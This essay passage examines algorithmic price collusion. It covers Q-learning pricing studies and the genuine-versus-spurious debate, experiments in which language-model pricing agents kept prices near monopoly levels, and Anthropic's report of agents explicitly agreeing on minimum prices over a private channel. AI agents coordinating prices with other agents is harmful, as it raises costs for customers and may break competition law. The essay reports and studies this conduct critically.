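|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | DC | 0.368 |
| high | high | CC | 0.337 |
| low | low | DD | 0.223 |
| high | low | CD | 0.118 |

These profits form a prisoner's dilemma, and Pavlov is a fixed point if the discount factor γ is above about 0.27. Den Boer and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 in their version of the market, so Pavlov would easily deter undercutting here.

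The analogy between the prisoner's dilemma and a real market leaves out a lot. Real sellers can choose from many prices and undercut each other by a cent. Demand changes, so the most profitable high price changes too, and sellers with different costs may disagree about what that price is. High profits also attract new sellers, whose behaviour the existing programs have never encountered.

Adding sellers can remove Pavlov's deterrent. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same market with four sellers. If three charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. One punishment period, in which all four charge the competitive price, would then cost it only about 0.12. That is less than the 0.14 it gained, so a single such period would not deter it at any discount factor.

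### Pricing programs and petrol stations

Bertrand and colleagues set out to explain results like those Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. In that study, two Q-learners with separate tables set prices in the two-seller market above. Each could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values, compared with eight Q-values in the prisoner's dilemma.

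den Boer and colleagues, who are critics of the study, summarise its results in detail. Nearly all the simulations settled, meaning that neither program's preferred price in any state changed for 100,000 periods in a row. On average, the programs gained between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring. Since monopoly prices raise profits by 51% in this market, the programs earned roughly 36% to 46% more than competing sellers would.

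High prices alone do not establish collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To check this, Calvano and his co-authors waited until the programs had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its own price in response, and prices typically took five to seven periods to return to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that this response was a punishment, based on its effect on the deviating program's profit. They also reported that the programs' final strategies were often best replies to each other, or close to it.

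Learning took between about 400,000 and several million periods. A program that changed its price every minute would need nine months for 400,000 periods. The researchers acknowledged the problem and suggested that sellers could train their programs before using them, or that other algorithms might learn faster.

There is also evidence from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. According to Lee's summary of Assad and co-authors (2024), profit margins in local markets with two sellers rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, since that should also have helped a station whose rival had not adopted the software.

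We can't tell from margins how the programs kept prices up. They might have learned to punish undercutting, or they might have rarely undercut each other. Software can also raise prices without learning to retaliate. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that when one seller adopts faster pricing technology than its rivals, all the sellers' prices rise.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

den Boer and colleagues argue that the 2020 simulations give no reason for alarm. They examined the same algorithm with only two prices and found that it converged to collusive strategies very slowly and often failed to. In many of their simulations, prices ended up above the competitive level without any strategy of reward and punishment to support them. Changing the algorithm's settings did not solve the problem. They also found that Q-learning could perform much worse than a simple alternative,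 which raises the question of why a seller would use it.

Other design choices also affect whether programs collude. Work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, cited by den Boer and colleagues, found that programs learned competitive prices when they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Banchio and Mantegazza found much the same for memoryless learners. Collusion learned in advance may not last, since Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that it broke down when they moved trained programs from the training environment to the market.

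The most specific objection concerns the forced price cut. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same price pattern as collusive ones. Suppose both sellers play Pavlov, except that seller A keeps its price high after seller B undercuts it. If researchers force A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price, as two Pavlov players would. But B can undercut A forever without being punished, earning 0.368 per period instead of 0.337. In this example, forcing each seller to cut its price in turn would reveal that A doesn't punish B. With 225 states, though, a few forced cuts test only a small part of each strategy.

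Calvano and his co-authors returned to the issue in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), which calls collusion genuine if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high and spurious if the programs have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Bertrand and colleagues cite the paper for the point that learners without memory cannot learn to retaliate. A study of such learners therefore cannot settle whether programs with memory collude genuinely. The forced price cut and the check for best replies were attempts to settle that question, and den Boer and colleagues object mainly to the forced price cut.

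Prices can also stay high when sellers neither retaliate nor fail to learn. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reported on recent findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a result about a game in which sellers choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. In this game, two algorithms can lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains an explicit threat and neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. This can happen even if one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, which cannot encode a threat because it does not respond to the other seller.

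### What the theorem adds

Bertrand and colleagues' theorem supports the "genuine" side of the dispute by proving that self-play can lead from constant defection to a strategy that deters undercutting. This doesn't have to take hundreds of thousands of periods, since the players in the earlier worked example reached Pavlov in 24 rounds.

However, that speed depends on an optimistic start and a small, shared table, so it does not resolve the objection that separate programs with thousands of table entries learn too slowly. The theorem also does not show whether programs learn to punish, which is the part of genuine collusion that critics doubt most. The neural-network experiment is more relevant here.

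The theorem does not directly explain the 2020 simulations either, because their starting values fail one of its conditions. The programs initially valued each price at what it would earn if charged forever against a rival that picks prices at random. In the two-price version of the market, this gives the high price a value of 4.55 in every state. Competing forever is worth 4.46, so the starting value is just high enough to get the players out of constant defection. But the theorem also requires a starting value above 5.57 for cooperating after CC.

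The 2020 programs also explored heavily for a long time. After 100,000 periods, a program still picked its price at random about 14% of the time, even with the fastest decline in exploration that den Boer and colleagues list. That much exploration gives a program many chances to replace its starting values with ones learned from experience, whereas Theorem 3.3 requires exploration to be rare.

### Language-model agents

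Sellers can also let a language model, a program that is trained on text and can follow written instructions, set their prices. Lee tested this in the four-seller market with the cheapest versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, each with its reasoning setting at the minimum.

The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention undercutting or coordination. In every period, the agent saw all four prices from the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, and measured results over the last 50 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

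| Sellers | Share of monopoly's extra profit | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, so the negative figure for GPT does not mean that the agents competed.

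Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Overall, the mixed markets gained 31% of the extra profit and the single-model markets 40%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets with two Gemini agents tended to be more collusive than expected from the single-model results, apparently because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped lowering its price early. In Lee's main test, none of the effects for individual mixtures remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one mixture.

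Some of these high prices look spurious. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every agent stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula, an agent could have raised its profit from about 0.03 to 0.46 by cutting its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00. Yet the agents described staying at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which nobody had a reason to deviate.

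Retaliation was also weak once prices had settled. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period about half the time. After that, they did so only 22% and 18% of the time, respectively. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini agents mostly tolerated this. However, Lee counted any undercut of at least one cent and did not force an agent to make a large cut, which might have provoked a stronger response. *Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, cites 2025 research in which AI agents did punish price cuts before returning to high prices.

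Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic does not report the agents' profits or the number of runs, so it is hard to compare the strength of the effect with Lee's results.

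Anthropic says such behaviour arises partly because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. This resembles self-play, but acting alike does not guarantee cooperation. In Anthropic's iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time and their rewards collapsed.

Bertrand and colleagues' theorem covers neither experiment. Its conditions apply to a Q-table, learning rate and starting values, which Lee's agents did not have. Those agents adapted only through the price history and their own notes. Their high prices are evidence about those models and instructions, but the proof does not predict or explain them.

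### When cooperation is the problem

Machine-learning researchers often want agents to cooperate. Anthropic says it is crucial that agents learn to coordinate effectively, but its report treats the price agreements as a failure. In their abstract, Bertrand and colleagues describe collusive price-setting as an example of cooperative behaviour in a social dilemma.

The two views differ because the prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' rewards, while prices in a market also affect customers. In Lee's four-seller market, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the sellers' combined profit by about 0.48 per period but costs customers about 0.66. A training method that reliably turned defectors into cooperators would therefore help agents that share a road or a computer network, but it would harm the customers of agents that set prices.

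### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement or of a concerted practice, a looser form of coordination between competitors. Two pricing programs that have learned Pavlov can collude without either, by observing and responding to each other's last price. Linklaters explains that tacit collusion of this kind is not itself unlawful, and that authorities have long found it difficult to distinguish from illegal price signalling. A ban on reacting to competitors' prices would be a poor solution, because it would also stop sellers from lowering their prices to match a rival's.

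Lee also points out that in the mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with either. A regulator looking for the seller that led prices up would find one that gained relatively little, and the seller that gained most might never have raised its price.

The draft 2026–27 plan of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists deterring algorithmic price collusion as a priority, and authorities in the EU and US are also paying more attention to it (Mohan, 2026, *Algorithmic collusion*). On the CMA's blog, *AI and collusion* (Croxson and Enser, 2026) discusses how AI and pricing algorithms could facilitate collusion and what businesses can do to reduce the risk. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026).

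Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, which discusses a paper involving the CMA and three other UK regulators, lists collusion between AI agents as a competition-law risk for businesses. This includes agents exchanging pricing signals or coordinating bids on their own.

The CMA's current enforcement is closer to traditional competition law. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that on 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott, and into CoStar, which runs a pricing tool. The CMA suspects the hotel chains of sharing competitively sensitive information through that tool. Investigators can look for evidence of such an exchange even if it took place through software.

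The CMA also advises businesses to keep competitively sensitive information out of their pricing algorithms and to be careful about using the same tool as a competitor, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*. A shared tool could make a real market more like the theorem's self-play. If one supplier's program learned from several sellers and set all their prices from the same learned values, it could raise those prices together, and no seller would have to risk raising its price first. Regulators could then investigate the supplier, whereas programs that learned separately might leave no evidence of coordination except the prices.
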